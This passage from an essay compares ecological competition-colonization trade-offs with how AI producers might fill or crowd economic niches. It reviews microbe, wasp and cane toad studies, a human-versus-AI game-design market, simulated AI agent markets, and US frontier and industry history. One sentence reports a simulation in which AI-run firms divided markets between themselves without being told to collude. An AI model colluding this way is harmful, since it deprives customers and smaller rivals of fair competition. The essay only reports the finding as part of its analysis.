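Laboratories had kept these species apart for at least 1,000 generations, so recent competition among them could not have produced the pattern. Cadotte and colleagues suspect that energy explains it. The good colonizers seemed to swim faster and for longer, while the good competitors moved less and used food more thoroughly. An AI firm doesn't have these physical limits, but it may still have to choose between spending on a quick launch and on a better product.

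*Competition–Colonization Trade-Offs and Disturbance Effects at Multiple Scales* (Cadotte, 2007) reports a later experiment with microbes, in which the effect of disturbance depended on which species were present. When most species were ones that do well late in succession, more disturbance reduced diversity within patches. Across the whole landscape, an intermediate rate of disturbance produced the widest range of patch ages and so suited the most species. If an economy consists mostly of settled trades, more upheaval could leave each town with fewer kinds of business even while the country as a whole keeps them all.

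Some laboratory communities lack the trade-off between competition and colonization. Limberger and Wickham (2011), in *Disturbance and diversity at two spatial scales*, kept single-celled ciliates in groups of four connected basins for eight weeks. In the most severe treatment, they replaced two of the four basins each week with basins that held food but no ciliates. Of the four species that grew in the experiment, two quickly approached extinction, and the fast growers dominated. Earlier measurements had shown no such trade-off in these species. The new openings did not help the slower species, which were not better competitors.

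Field evidence is weaker still. In *Coexistence of competing parasitoids on a patchily distributed host*, Amarasekare (2000) studied two wasps that lay their eggs in the eggs of harlequin bugs. The larvae of one species usually beat those of the other. If the weaker species survived by spreading better, the stronger one should have been missing from the most isolated patches, but it was missing from the least productive ones. Experiments confirmed that the weaker wasp didn't need to spread better to survive. When the stronger wasp disappeared from some sites, the cause appeared to be a large fall in the supply of hosts rather than greater distance between patches.

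The weaker wasp, like the grass above Bardi's treeline, survives in places too poor for its rival. A village shop might survive an AI-run chain in the same way, because the village has too few customers to attract the chain.

Even a real trade-off may be too weak to let species coexist. Levine and Rees (2002), in *Coexistence and Relative Abundance in Annual Plant Assemblages*, used measurements from real plants in models. A species with seeds twice as heavy produces about half as many, but they estimated from competition experiments that its competitive effect is only about 54 percent greater. In the models, this kind of trade-off did not produce coexistence, even when they divided the habitat into 10,000 patches.

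Levine and Rees found coexistence only when they changed the rules so that any advantage in seed size meant total victory, as in the strict patch model. Many species could then survive, but the best competitors became the most common, while in nature small-seeded colonizers are usually the most common. Models in which species tolerated different conditions reproduced the natural pattern. Since a better business usually takes only some of its rival's customers, their original model, with its milder competition, seems closer to most markets.

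Cadotte and colleagues respond to such negative findings by arguing that many field studies measure how far seeds travel but not whether they establish a population. This is a fair objection to studies that look only at seeds, but it does not explain the negative finding in wasps. Yu and Wilson suggest that trade-offs between stages of colonization, such as between producing many offspring and sending them far, may be much more common in nature than trade-offs between colonizing and competing.

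### After the front has passed

The hopeful argument would be safer if expansionists stayed specialized for expansion after new ground ran out. Cane toads provide a partial test. People brought them to Australia in 1935 to control beetles in sugar cane, and the toads have been spreading across the tropical north since. Alford, Brown and colleagues report in *Comparisons through time and space suggest rapid evolution of dispersal behaviour* that the invasion now advances about five times as fast as in its early years.

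Part of the reason is that the fastest toads reach the front together and breed with one another. Their offspring inherit some of that speed, and the fastest of those offspring lead the next advance. Biologists call this spatial sorting, and it can favour speed even when speed does nothing for survival or breeding. *The straight and narrow path* reports that radio-tracked toads at the front took straighter routes than those behind it. *Reid's paradox revisited* compared toads from different regions under the same conditions and found that the tendency to disperse rose steadily with distance from where the invasion began, so local conditions probably do not explain all of the difference.

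The pattern changes once the front has moved on. Clarke, Shine and Phillips report in *May the selective force be with you* that toads at the front have longer arms for their size than toads in places invaded 10 to 20 years earlier. Longer arms help a toad travel but probably weaken a male's grip on a female during mating. If toads breed at about a year old, the difference develops within perhaps 10 to 20 generations. For *Tradeoffs between dispersal and reproduction at an invasion front of cane toads*, Kelehear and Shine dissected more than 1,200 toads from a single site and found rapid changes in body shape and reproductive traits within three years of the first arrivals. Some of the change in so short a time may be due to slower toads arriving from behind, even if the pioneers' descendants evolved little.

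So the toads do seem to lose some of their specialization for spreading, but that doesn't mean they become better competitors against other species. The studies compare toads with other toads, and toads already occupy the land behind the front. The studies don't show a colonizer evolving the ability to take ground from a stronger species that had kept it out.

Other species give little reason to expect a fixed sequence in which good colonizers arrive first and good competitors replace them. Among bluebirds that have expanded their range, the birds that disperse more also tend to be more aggressive. After colonization, less aggressive birds that invest more in their young become more common. *Competition–colonisation trade‐offs are found among but not within wind‐dispersed Pinus species*, a 2022 study of six pine species, found a trade-off between competing and colonizing across species, but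 not between individuals of the same species. A variant that spreads well therefore need not compete badly.

An AI firm could change much faster than any of these organisms. A toad born with long arms keeps them after the front has moved on, and toads can spread a better body plan only by reproducing. If one AI agent learns how to run a profitable bakery, its owner can install the same method in a thousand others that week. The slow steps would often be outside the software, such as obtaining a medical licence or persuading patients to leave a doctor they have known for twenty years.

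## Experimental and simulated markets with AI producers

In the microbes that Cadotte and colleagues studied, fast colonizers were usually weak competitors. If AI producers had a similar weakness, people could beat them in markets that both entered. In the most direct test so far, people and an AI designed computer games for the same paying customers, and the AI's games sold for more.

### A market for computer games

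*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 1,025 people in the United States and more than 1,600 games.

In the first study, 296 amateurs each designed three games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and improved it by sending three rounds of messages to an AI coding agent, testing the result after each round. For the AI's own games, a second AI model received a standard request to make the same kind of basic game more creative, engaging and fun, and wrote a single message to the same coding agent. Because that agent wrote the code in both cases, the study tested whether the amateurs or the second model had better ideas for the games.

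The amateurs then became customers. After trying a game, they stated the most they would pay to play it for at least a minute instead of the basic version. A computer drew a random price of up to a dollar, and they bought the game if the price was below their maximum. Customers had no reason to understate their maximum, because the random draw set the price they paid. A human designer received the customer's stated maximum as a bonus.

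On average, customers offered $0.47 for AI-designed games and $0.37 for human-designed ones. The AI's games were ahead at every decile of the price distribution except the lowest, so a few very poor human designs do not explain the whole gap. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no group of exceptional people whose games beat the AI's best.

The second study recruited 180 game developers, graphic designers and content creators. In the third, 549 new customers judged these professionals' games alongside those of the amateurs and the AI. Customers rated the professionals' games higher than the amateurs' on a combined index of fun, creativity, polish and clarity, but lower than the AI's. The professionals' higher ratings didn't clearly lead to higher prices. Their games fetched $0.35 on average and the amateurs' $0.37, although different customers set the two prices.

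The AI's advantage seems to lie in its ideas. It sent one message per game, averaging 235 words, while all of a professional's messages about a game averaged 89 words in total and an amateur's averaged 60. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people find it hard to think of ideas and judge them, while an AI can produce many at once. People who had watched the AI design a game later made games that customers rated as more fun, creative and polished, but those games still sold for less than the AI's.

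Labeling games as human-designed or AI-designed made little difference to the AI's lead, which across the studies was 6.8 cents without labels and 6.0 cents with them. The published p-value implies a margin of error of about six cents on that change, so customers may have had a modest preference for human work, but not enough to offset the AI's lead. Without labels, customers could not tell the games apart, putting the chance that a person had designed a game at 59 percent for the AI's games and 58 percent for the human ones.

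The designers did not expect this result. Amateurs had predicted that their own games would beat the AI's by 9 cents, and professionals had predicted a margin of 17 cents. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game. People this confident may stay in a trade and put off retraining until the AI has already taken their customers.

### How far the result extends

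Several design choices favoured people. The human designers could test and revise their games, while the AI got one attempt and the same generic request every time. In the first study, the designers were also the customers, so they could consult their own tastes, and they knew from having just designed games how much effort it took. An AI that could test its games would probably have won by a larger margin.

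However, the games took minutes to make and about a minute to play. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their findings to apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs. They are less sure about scientific research, or about music and books, where a few stars earn most of the money. Labeling work "human" also doesn't test whether customers would pay more for work by someone they know.

Customers in the experiment compared each game with its basic version rather than choosing between a human game and an AI game, so no designer lost a sale to the AI. The AI's lead in the first study was also modest, at 0.31 standard deviations. If customers' valuations were independent and followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI game would be worth more than a randomly chosen human one about 59 percent of the time, whereas the stronger type in the strict patch equations always wins.

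But a modest lead in quality matters more if the AI also produces much faster. The typical amateur took 54 minutes to complete the study, which involved making three designs and up to four purchases. A seller that can produce a hundred games in that time can discard the worst ninety and still have more to sell than the amateur.

Designing a game by typing requests to a coding agent is a new kind of work. Some commentators expected such tools to open creative production to many more people, and in this experiment they did. Amateurs made games that strangers would pay for, and almost nine in ten of these amateurs enjoyed the work at least moderately. But an AI using the same tools made better games on its own. The new creative market therefore did not protect people from AI competition, and the AI showed no competitive weakness that would confine it to the frontier.

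Some models assume a lasting human advantage. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), for example, simulates a market of human and AI creators in which AI work costs 5 percent as much as human work but never exceeds 65 percent of its quality. Some human creators stay in the market, but the simulation's parameters were chosen to produce that outcome. The games experiment contradicts the cap on quality, at least for short games.

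### Whether AI agents spread out or pile up

People might still find gaps between AI producers if those producers specialize. Simulated markets give mixed evidence on whether they do.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a simulated freelance platform. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains a skill instead. The platform ranks bids by price and by the agent's reputation for that type of job. The paper measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents have equal shares and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. Among 100 agents that acted at random, the coefficient fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64 types.

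These agents acted at random, so they did not look for gaps. Work spread out because the platform kept a separate reputation for each type of job, so success in one gave no advantage in another. A company whose reputation carried over from accounting to legal work could be much harder to keep out of either.

Chiu and colleagues then had eight language models and two simple fixed strategies compete for 16 jobs a round. The most successful model took 15 percent of the market and the least successful 3.7 percent. These shares are weak evidence of healthy competition, because the rules prevented a monopoly by limiting each agent to three jobs a round, or about 19 percent of those on offer. Outside the simulation, an agent that could pay for enough computing power could copy itself and do all 16.

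Capacity limits also helped newcomers in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), which simulates AI agents choosing freight carriers. The agents had the same preferences, so they crowded onto one carrier on the first day, before any carrier had a record. Once it was full, the extra demand went to other carriers within days, including newcomers without ratings. A human business could survive on such overflow, but only while the favourite supplier can't expand.

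In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a new supplier enters a market. Ten simulated users chose among six AI models to answer factual questions and gradually came to favour those that answered correctly. Halfway through, a seventh model joined. Kim and colleagues measured market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and about 1,667 for six equal suppliers.

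| Late entrant | Entrant's share after entry | Share expected from accuracy alone | Index before entry | Index after entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, the most accurate model | 36% | 29% | 1,941 | 2,430 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, a middling model | 12% | 13% | 3,177 | 3,789 |

Concentration rose in both cases, even though each entry added a supplier. When Qwen3 entered, the previous leader kept its 29 percent, while two weaker models fell from about 14 percent each to about 5. Qwen3 already had just over half of the market when DeepSeek entered, and Qwen3's share then grew further. Some of the increase in concentration might have happened without an entrant, because users were still learning which models to trust. The users also all wanted correct answers, so a weaker model had no separate niche to serve.

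Specialists did better in *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), where agents bid for the right to perform the next step of a task and grow richer when their work leads to success. The system copies rich agents with small changes and replaces bankrupt ones. Qi and colleagues added a generalist with every tool to an economy of financial research agents that had one tool each. The number of generalists rose briefly, then fell back to one, while two kinds of specialist grew to roughly five to eight agents each. The specialists had developed precise instructions for narrow problems, while the generalist's instructions had become broad and diluted.

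All these agents ran on the same model, so the generalist had more tools but no more ability. The result also concerns agents rather than their owners. A single expansionist firm could still run a different specialist in every niche.

Agents also took on different roles in *When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), where 25 agents from five model families had to hire one another. Every six rounds, the simulation removed the poorest agent and copied the richest, a rule that rewards accumulation. Some families worked mainly as contractors and others mainly as clients, without being assigned these roles. A few strong performers won a disproportionate share of the contracts. The Gini coefficient for contracts was 0.39, compared with 0.28 when agents did all their own work.

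Wealth, however, was more equal with trade than without it, and the average agent became 3.2 times as rich. Each agent received two new tasks every round that it could pass on to others, so even the worst worker always had something to trade. People who lost their jobs to AI would need a comparable source of income, such as land or shares, to benefit in the same way.

AI suppliers may also divide a market rather than compete for it. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI-run firms selling several goods split the markets between them without being told to collude. Such restraint would help human producers only if they were also rivals worth accommodating. A firm has reason to leave a rival's market alone if the rival can retaliate, but a small producer such as a village baker probably can't.

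### When demand moves or dries up

Chiu and colleagues also changed which work paid best. They gave some agents a prompt telling them to assess their own skills, study rivals and plan ahead. When a badly paid type of job suddenly became well paid, these agents raised its share of their bids by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for agents with a standard prompt. The agents told to plan ahead returned to their old speciality if established agents outcompeted them for the new work.

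Producers could retreat in the same way on a larger scale when a frontier fills up, but an expansionist might move into someone else's speciality instead of returning to its own.

In another test, the researchers simulated recessions in which few jobs appeared and each paid only a dollar. The agents with the planning prompt trained in 25 percent of rounds during recessions, up from 9 percent in normal times, and bid aggressively again when pay recovered. If AI firms responded the same way, people in settled trades could face less competition during a recession and stronger rivals afterward.

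In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) varied demand on a larger scale. They put 100 AI agents in a simulated district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 registered businesses. Raising tourist arrivals twelvefold multiplied business revenue by 4.6. The number of businesses making any sales rose from 304 to 458, and their average revenue roughly tripled. Wages barely changed, and the agents almost never adjusted their prices.

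These agents did not behave like expansionists, which would have invested spare money. Regmi and colleagues gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each, and thirteen simulated days later the agents still held about 97 percent of it. Language models therefore do not automatically seek growth when they have money. The result may be specific to the setup, though, since replacing the underlying model changed every outcome the researchers measured.

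### The number of niches is fixed

In the Pokhara simulation, the number of active businesses grew by 50 percent, to 458, but all of them were already on the list of 762. Higher demand from tourists only activated dormant businesses. The agents could not have responded by inventing a kind of business that the town had never had.

The researchers also decided what work was available in the other markets. Conlon and Schwardmann chose the product, Kim and colleagues supplied the questions, and the agents studied by Liu and colleagues drew from a pool of 234 tasks. Chiu and colleagues varied the number of job types from one to 64 across separate runs, but the agents could not add new types themselves. These experiments can show who holds a niche once it exists, but not whether an AI economy would keep creating new ones.

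Many economic simulations contain only two agents and follow fixed rules of interaction, according to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026). *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* adds that the language model inside each agent stays the same, so agents don't acquire lasting new skills. Adding more agents would not be enough to fix these simulations, because an economy can hardly make many discoveries, or run out of them, if its members cannot learn to do anything new.

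Whether trade appears can depend on the rules of the simulated world, including what it lets agents make, as well as on the agents. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) studies agents with no assigned economic roles. In a version without production, they talked and governed public provision but transferred almost nothing of substance to one another.

A better test would let agents invent products, let customers decide whether to buy them, and then make new openings scarcer. *OpenLife* (2026) is a step towards the first of these, giving six agents internet access and a means of payment. After about twelve weeks, the agents had earned their first income from outside the project, which is far too little evidence to show whether such agents would create new lines of work or take over existing ones.

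## The historical record: new industries, new jobs and the end of free land

Real economies, unlike the simulated ones, add niches that nobody listed beforehand. In the 1900 US census, Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as bicycle merchant. Ten years later, both called themselves inventors of aeroplanes. By 1950, "airplane designer" was common enough for the Census Bureau to include it in its index of job titles.

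In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues used that index to estimate how much present-day work is new. Census clerks use its tens of thousands of job titles to classify what people write on their forms. If clerks keep seeing a title that fits no entry, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions from 1930 to 2018 and discarded titles that only reworded old ones. They estimate that roughly 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had jobs with titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production work.

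The Bureau does not record how many people hold each title, so the estimate assumes that every title within an occupation has the same number of workers. If 30 of an occupation's 40 titles are new, three quarters of its workers count as doing new work. A partial check against detailed records from the 1940 census found that occupations with a larger share of new titles did have more people in them, but less than proportionally, so the 60 percent estimate may be too high. Many new titles also describe a narrower version of an old trade, such as "solar electrician", which was added in 2018.

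Older kinds of work came to make up a smaller share of employment, but they did not shrink as a group. US employment more than tripled between 1940 and 2018, so the 40 percent of workers with older titles outnumbered the entire workforce of 1940. The same outcome is possible in the patch equations when the number of patches grows. Individual trades could still collapse, as farm employment did. The Bureau rarely deletes obsolete titles, so we can't tell from the index which kinds of work disappeared.

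### Who got the new work

Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared in much the same occupations as existing work, including middle-paid factory and office jobs. After 1980 it shifted towards well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. Workers with degrees moved into new professional jobs as new middle-paid work became scarcer. For workers without degrees, most of the new work that replaced it was in low-paid personal and health services.

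To find out where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues matched the text of US patents to occupations. They classed a patent as augmenting if it resembled what an occupation produces, and as automating if it resembled the tasks its workers perform. For example, they linked a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails to the output of beauty workers, and a 1976 patent for a mail-processing machine to the tasks of mail handlers. New job titles appeared in occupations with many augmenting patents, but automating patents did not predict them. The same pattern held when they used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to isolate the effect of innovation. Demand also mattered, since competition from Chinese imports slowed the appearance of new titles in the occupations it affected.

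Automation also reduced employment in the occupations exposed to it. This effect seems to have become stronger after 1980, while the boost from augmentation did not.

The census index of job titles covers only work that people do. Autor and colleagues note that automation may create new tasks for machines, but they cannot measure these tasks. If AI agents filled every new niche, niches could therefore open faster than ever without adding any titles to the index.

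### New products and the firms that make them

New job titles also don't show whether an innovation added a market or took one from somebody else. Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019), in *How Destructive is Innovation?*, estimated the split for private US businesses outside farming. They could not observe products directly, so they inferred innovation from changes in employment. In their model, a firm grows suddenly when it takes over a rival's product, while the rival shrinks, and gradually when it improves its own. The table shows how much each kind of innovation contributed to productivity growth, and how many new products arrived every five years.

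| Period | Creative destruction | New varieties | Firms' improvements to their own products | New products per 100 existing ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–1993 | 27.5% | 13.4% | 59.1% | 11.8 |
| 1993–2003 | 27.9% | 8.6% | 63.5% | 9.5 |
| 2003–2013 | 22.7% | 4.6% | 72.7% | 3.2 |

Most growth came from firms improving what they already sold, which benefits customers but gives newcomers no opening. New product varieties contributed least, though they best support the argument that innovation keeps opening new niches.

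The last column is the closest measure in these data of the rate at which patches open. It implies that the number of products grew by about 2.3 percent a year in the first decade and 0.6 percent in the last. The colonizer in the earlier worked example, with disturbance at 5 percent a year, needed patches to open at about 1.7 percent a year. Its spreading rates were invented, so the comparison only illustrates the scale. Still, a lasting fall of this size in the growth rate would count as a closing frontier.

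But the estimate depends heavily on the size of the workforce. Employment growth slowed from 2.4 to 0.5 percent a year while the average firm stayed about the same size, and Garcia-Macia and colleagues inferred that fewer new products were arriving. An economy whose workers are software could add workers much faster, so the trend is weak evidence of how many products it would create. The model also fits the data imperfectly. In the last decade, firms that less than tripled in size created 36 percent of new jobs, but the model predicts 21 percent.

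Klenow and Li (2020), in *Innovative Growth Accounting*, used data from the same census database but found a different breakdown of growth. They treated each plant, such as a shop or factory, as a separate product. Firms' improvements to their own products again produced about 60 percent of growth, but new varieties produced 27 percent and creative destruction only 13 percent. Many plants that closed were small, which suggested that they had become obsolete rather than lost out to a better rival. New plants were also smaller than existing ones on average, so Klenow and Li inferred that most added something new.

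This method can count a coffee chain's new branch as a new variety even if it opens opposite an old café. New varieties may therefore contribute twice as much to growth as creative destruction, or less than half as much, depending on how researchers define a product. There is much firmer evidence that both contribute less than incumbents' own improvements.

Firms up to five years old employed 15.5 percent of workers in 2003–2013, down 8 percentage points from 1983–1993. But Klenow and Li attribute almost half of productivity growth to firms this young, about three times their share of employment.

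The rate at which new firms enter is a poor measure of innovation. Entry declined over the three decades Klenow and Li studied, yet productivity growth rose from 1.15 percent a year in 1982–1995 to 2.82 percent in 1996–2005. Firms' improvements to their own products accounted for nearly nine tenths of that rise. Applications to start a US business jumped in 2020 and stayed high afterward, but most applicants never hire anyone, so these figures don't show that the frontier has reopened.

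### How soon followers arrive

A newcomer's earnings from a new market depend partly on how long it has no competitors. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time between a product's first sale and the arrival of competitors for 46 major innovations. This interval fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced in 1967–1986. They attribute the change mainly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the pioneer's cost advantage. Larger markets also attracted competitors sooner. If new markets opened at a constant rate, a fall of this size would mean about 90 percent fewer markets with only one supplier at any given time.

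The trend is probably real, but the exact figures are uncertain. Poletti, Engelland and Ling point out in *An Empirical Study of Declining Lead Times* that 46 products are few for a whole century, that the original researchers picked them with hindsight, and that the trade directory used for dates came out only once a year. Their own study of launches up to 2004 found that the first firm's lead was still shrinking significantly, but that the second firm's lead over the third had shrunk only slightly.

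A pioneer can hold off rivals for a while, as the history of the spreadsheet shows. VisiCalc, the first user-friendly spreadsheet, went on sale in May 1979, and its first competitor appeared nine months later. That competitor and a later one from Microsoft were better products, but both failed because VisiCalc's maker had won over the computer manufacturers, who sold the program with their machines. Lotus 1-2-3 overcame this advantage in 1983 by advertising directly to consumers on television. Lotus then bought VisiCalc's maker and withdrew the program. Microsoft tried again in 1987 with Excel and overtook Lotus, helped by its control of Windows. An expansionist AI firm might likewise use its strength in one market to win another where it had once failed.

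Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, identify four things that can help a pioneer keep its market: technology it can protect, scarce resources it can buy up first, customers who find switching expensive, and products that become more useful as more people use them. Followers save on research and on teaching customers what the product is for. They cite studies by the economist Edwin Mansfield in which imitators could copy patented innovations for about 65 percent of the pioneer's costs, and had successfully copied 60 percent of them within four years. Another study found that pioneers were more profitable for the first 12 to 14 years, after which followers tended to do better. Some research probably overstates pioneers' advantage, because records may begin with the first successful firm and omit earlier ones that failed.

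Some management researchers describe these firms in terms close to ecology's. In 1980 Jack Brittain and John Freeman distinguished semiconductor firms that reach new markets first from the more efficient firms that later displace them. Constantinos Markides and Paul Geroski call the two types colonizers and consolidators. They argue that creating a market takes skills that conflict with those needed to turn it into a mass market.

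The trade-off has exceptions even in semiconductors. Lieberman and Montgomery describe how Samsung was first with successive generations of memory chips, and led in each, because it reinvested the high early profits from one generation in the next. Bayus and Agarwal (2007) found that firms diversifying from other industries survived better than start-ups if they entered a new industry early, but start-ups survived better among late entrants. Where companies do face a trade-off, it may come largely from culture and management, since people who enjoy improvising a new product are often bored by running a mature one. An AI-run firm could use a different set of agents for each job.

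### The end of free land

In 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued that free land in the West had made Americans individualistic, socially mobile and democratic, and that the frontier had closed. He relied on the 1890 census. The Census Bureau classed land with fewer than two people per square mile as frontier, and by 1890 scattered settlements had broken up the frontier so much that the Bureau could no longer draw a line around it.

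Two people per square mile is a low threshold. It leaves 320 acres for each person, twice the 160 acres that the Homestead Act of 1862 offered a settler for a whole family. Settlers went on claiming homesteads for decades after the frontier closed on the census map.

The land had not been empty either. García-Jimeno and Robinson (2011) point out in *The Myth of the Frontier* that indigenous peoples lived on most frontiers in the Americas, and that expansion took their land and often their lives. Much of the open frontier consisted of niches where people already lived, so it did not draw settlers away from such niches. Governments treated the land as free when the people living there could not enforce their claims.

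As good unclaimed land ran short, many Americans who might once have moved west went to cities, which held about 35 percent of the population in 1890 and just over half in 1920. Others irrigated dry land, with federal support from 1902, or crossed into Canada to farm the prairies. Turner expected Americans to keep seeking a wider field for their energy. By the end of 1898, the United States had annexed Hawaii and gone to war with Spain, although the shortage of free land was at most one of several causes.

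Settlers also kept demanding land that was already occupied. Two months after Turner's lecture, more than 100,000 people raced to claim plots in the Cherokee Outlet, in present-day Oklahoma. The government had pressed the Cherokee Nation to sell it. Under an 1887 law, the government had also begun dividing reservations into private plots and opening the remaining land to settlers. Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934.

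Factories and cities were growing as free land ran out, but these new opportunities were not enough to protect people whose property rights were weak. Because those opportunities existed, this history can't show what expansionists do when every frontier closes.

García-Jimeno and Robinson also dispute Turner's view that the frontier itself made the United States democratic. They estimate that in 1850 frontier land made up 72.5 percent of the United States, 85 percent of Canada, at least three quarters of Brazil and all of Uruguay. The countries differed in who received the land. The Homestead Act gave small farms to settlers, and Costa Rica and Colombia had comparable laws. In Argentina, elites took much of the land, and officials broke promises to some settlers, who therefore lost farms they had opened.

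To test this, García-Jimeno and Robinson compared 21 countries, using a score from 1 to 7 for how strongly other institutions constrained the head of government in 1850. The coefficients for their narrow measure of the frontier imply that countries with 10 percentage points more frontier land were about $200 per person poorer in 2007 if they had a score of 1. Countries with that much more frontier land were about $2,200 per person richer at a score of 3, and about $6,900 richer at a score of 7.

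The result is tentative, as they acknowledge. Only the United States and Canada scored 7, so the largest estimated benefit depends on two countries that may have prospered for other reasons. The measure also counts desert and good farmland equally. They also found that countries with larger frontiers have been more democratic since 1950, and that this link did not depend on the earlier institutions.

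Libecap (2018), in *Property Rights to Frontier Land and Minerals*, describes one way land allocation could have had such lasting effects. Ordinary settlers in the English colonies could own small plots outright, sell them and borrow against them, which gave them money to invest and a stake in politics. In Latin America, rulers granted large tracts to elites and kept mineral rights for the state. Libecap draws these links from existing research and does not test them separately.

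In an AI economy, the equivalent question is who may own new markets and resources. If lawmakers wait to set the rules until a few firms have claimed most of these markets and resources, those firms will have the money and the motive to block broader ownership.

### From land to algorithms

Agwara, Auerswald and Higginbotham (2015), in *Algorithms and the Changing Frontier*, describe four successive American frontiers: agricultural from the 1610s to the 1880s, industrial from the 1890s to the 1930s, scientific from the 1940s to the 1980s, and algorithmic since the 1990s. On the algorithmic frontier, shared standards let different firms' production methods work together, which they argue better explains what people call globalization. If a new frontier has opened each time an old one closed, another may follow the algorithmic one.

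However, the meaning of "frontier" changes over this history. On the agricultural frontier, land farmed by one family was unavailable to others, and a census could measure how much remained. Industry depends less on territory. A second steel mill can open beside the first if customers want more steel, so demand usually sets the limit. Using scientific knowledge doesn't deplete it. Algorithms are also easy to share, but running them takes chips and electricity, and the firms that sell them need customers.

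Only land filled up in the sense Turner meant. Science has no equivalent of the threshold of two people per square mile, and researchers did not stop making discoveries when the algorithmic era began. Agwara and colleagues date the dominant interpretations of the frontier but do not measure how many openings each frontier supplied. Their sequence is therefore weak evidence that another frontier will open on time.

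A closed frontier can also reopen without any innovation. After Spain expelled the Jesuits from its empire in 1767, the religious orders that replaced them in Paraguay could not keep the missions going. Within decades the state had lost control of the territories, and they had become frontier again. Something similar might happen in an AI economy if a large company failed and left its markets unserved, but people in those markets could lose services they depended on.

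### Openings that needed people

People did the work on each of these frontiers, and because they were scarce, ordinary workers sometimes shared in the gains. Colonial land earned little until somebody farmed it, so some English colonies granted 50 acres or more to anyone who paid for an immigrant's passage. In return, the immigrant worked for the sponsor for five to seven years and could then own land and vote. According to Libecap, this system may account for half to two thirds of white male immigration to the colonies between 1630 and 1776.

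The same grants encouraged planters to import enslaved people, who had no such prospects. A labour shortage helped workers only if the law let them eventually leave their employer and own property.

Even the most expansionist companies of recent decades grew by hiring. Klenow and Li find that employment grew much faster than revenue per worker at Walmart, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and several other large firms. Much of the money these companies spent on expansion therefore went to wages. An AI-run firm can expand by copying its agents instead, and the money then goes to whoever owns the chips and power stations.

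People were also slow to fill new niches, because they had to train, move house or find an employer. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered the census index only in 2000, although people had done that work in earlier decades. A young person could hear about a growing occupation, study for it and still find vacancies. The 3.4-year lead that Agarwal and Gort measured also dates from a time when rivals had to recruit engineers and build factories. If software can learn a new occupation in a week and copy itself into every vacancy, people may never get to do that work.

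The same slowness protected people in old occupations. A declining trade could shrink over a generation as older workers retired and their children chose other work. Many farmers' children, for example, moved to cities. AI agents that could take over a trade in every town within a year would leave its workers no time to adjust.

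## Where the output of deployed AI has gone

People already use AI to write software, novels, songs and scientific papers in huge quantities. Whether this work has opened new niches or crowded into occupied ones depends on how much people produce with AI, how many distinct things they produce, and how much of the output anyone uses. New apps that nobody opens don't expand the frontier, because a niche has to generate income for its supplier. Even an app that people use may only have drawn them away from another one.

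Nearly all of these systems work for people and firms, who choose projects they expect to be profitable. The evidence therefore shows how AI is used today in pursuit of profit. An expansionist agent choosing for itself might pick different projects.

### More apps, but no more use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, as they adopted three generations of AI tools. The first, autocomplete, suggests code while the developer types. The second writes and edits code alongside the developer, and the third takes a task and finishes it alone. They estimated the effects by comparing each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the sum of the three tools' effects.

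| What they counted | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects a developer worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 30 percent rise in releases leaves out agents that work alone, because the data can't show what they contributed to a release. If they are also left out of the commit figure, commits rise by about 145 percent, still nearly five times the rise in releases. The figure for projects includes old ones that a developer returned to, so it isn't a count of new products either.

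Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and deciding what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and this human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. In the fitted model of Demirer and colleagues, people contribute about a quarter of each stage, so the weak-link formula implies that an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59 percent. Autocomplete raised the number of files changed by about half, but agents that work alongside developers nearly tripled it. They passed the 59 percent limit because they do more than write code. The bottleneck may keep moving towards the final release as agents learn to review and test.

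More software is reaching the public. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 in 2026. New apps on Google's Play Store declined for years, to about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000 a month.

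Use of new apps did not rise along with releases. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps collected in their first three months. The totals were roughly flat on the two phone stores and falling on Chrome's, where the decline had begun before coding agents arrived. During 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with at least ten ratings fell from about 21 to 14 percent, enough to offset a 50 percent increase in releases.

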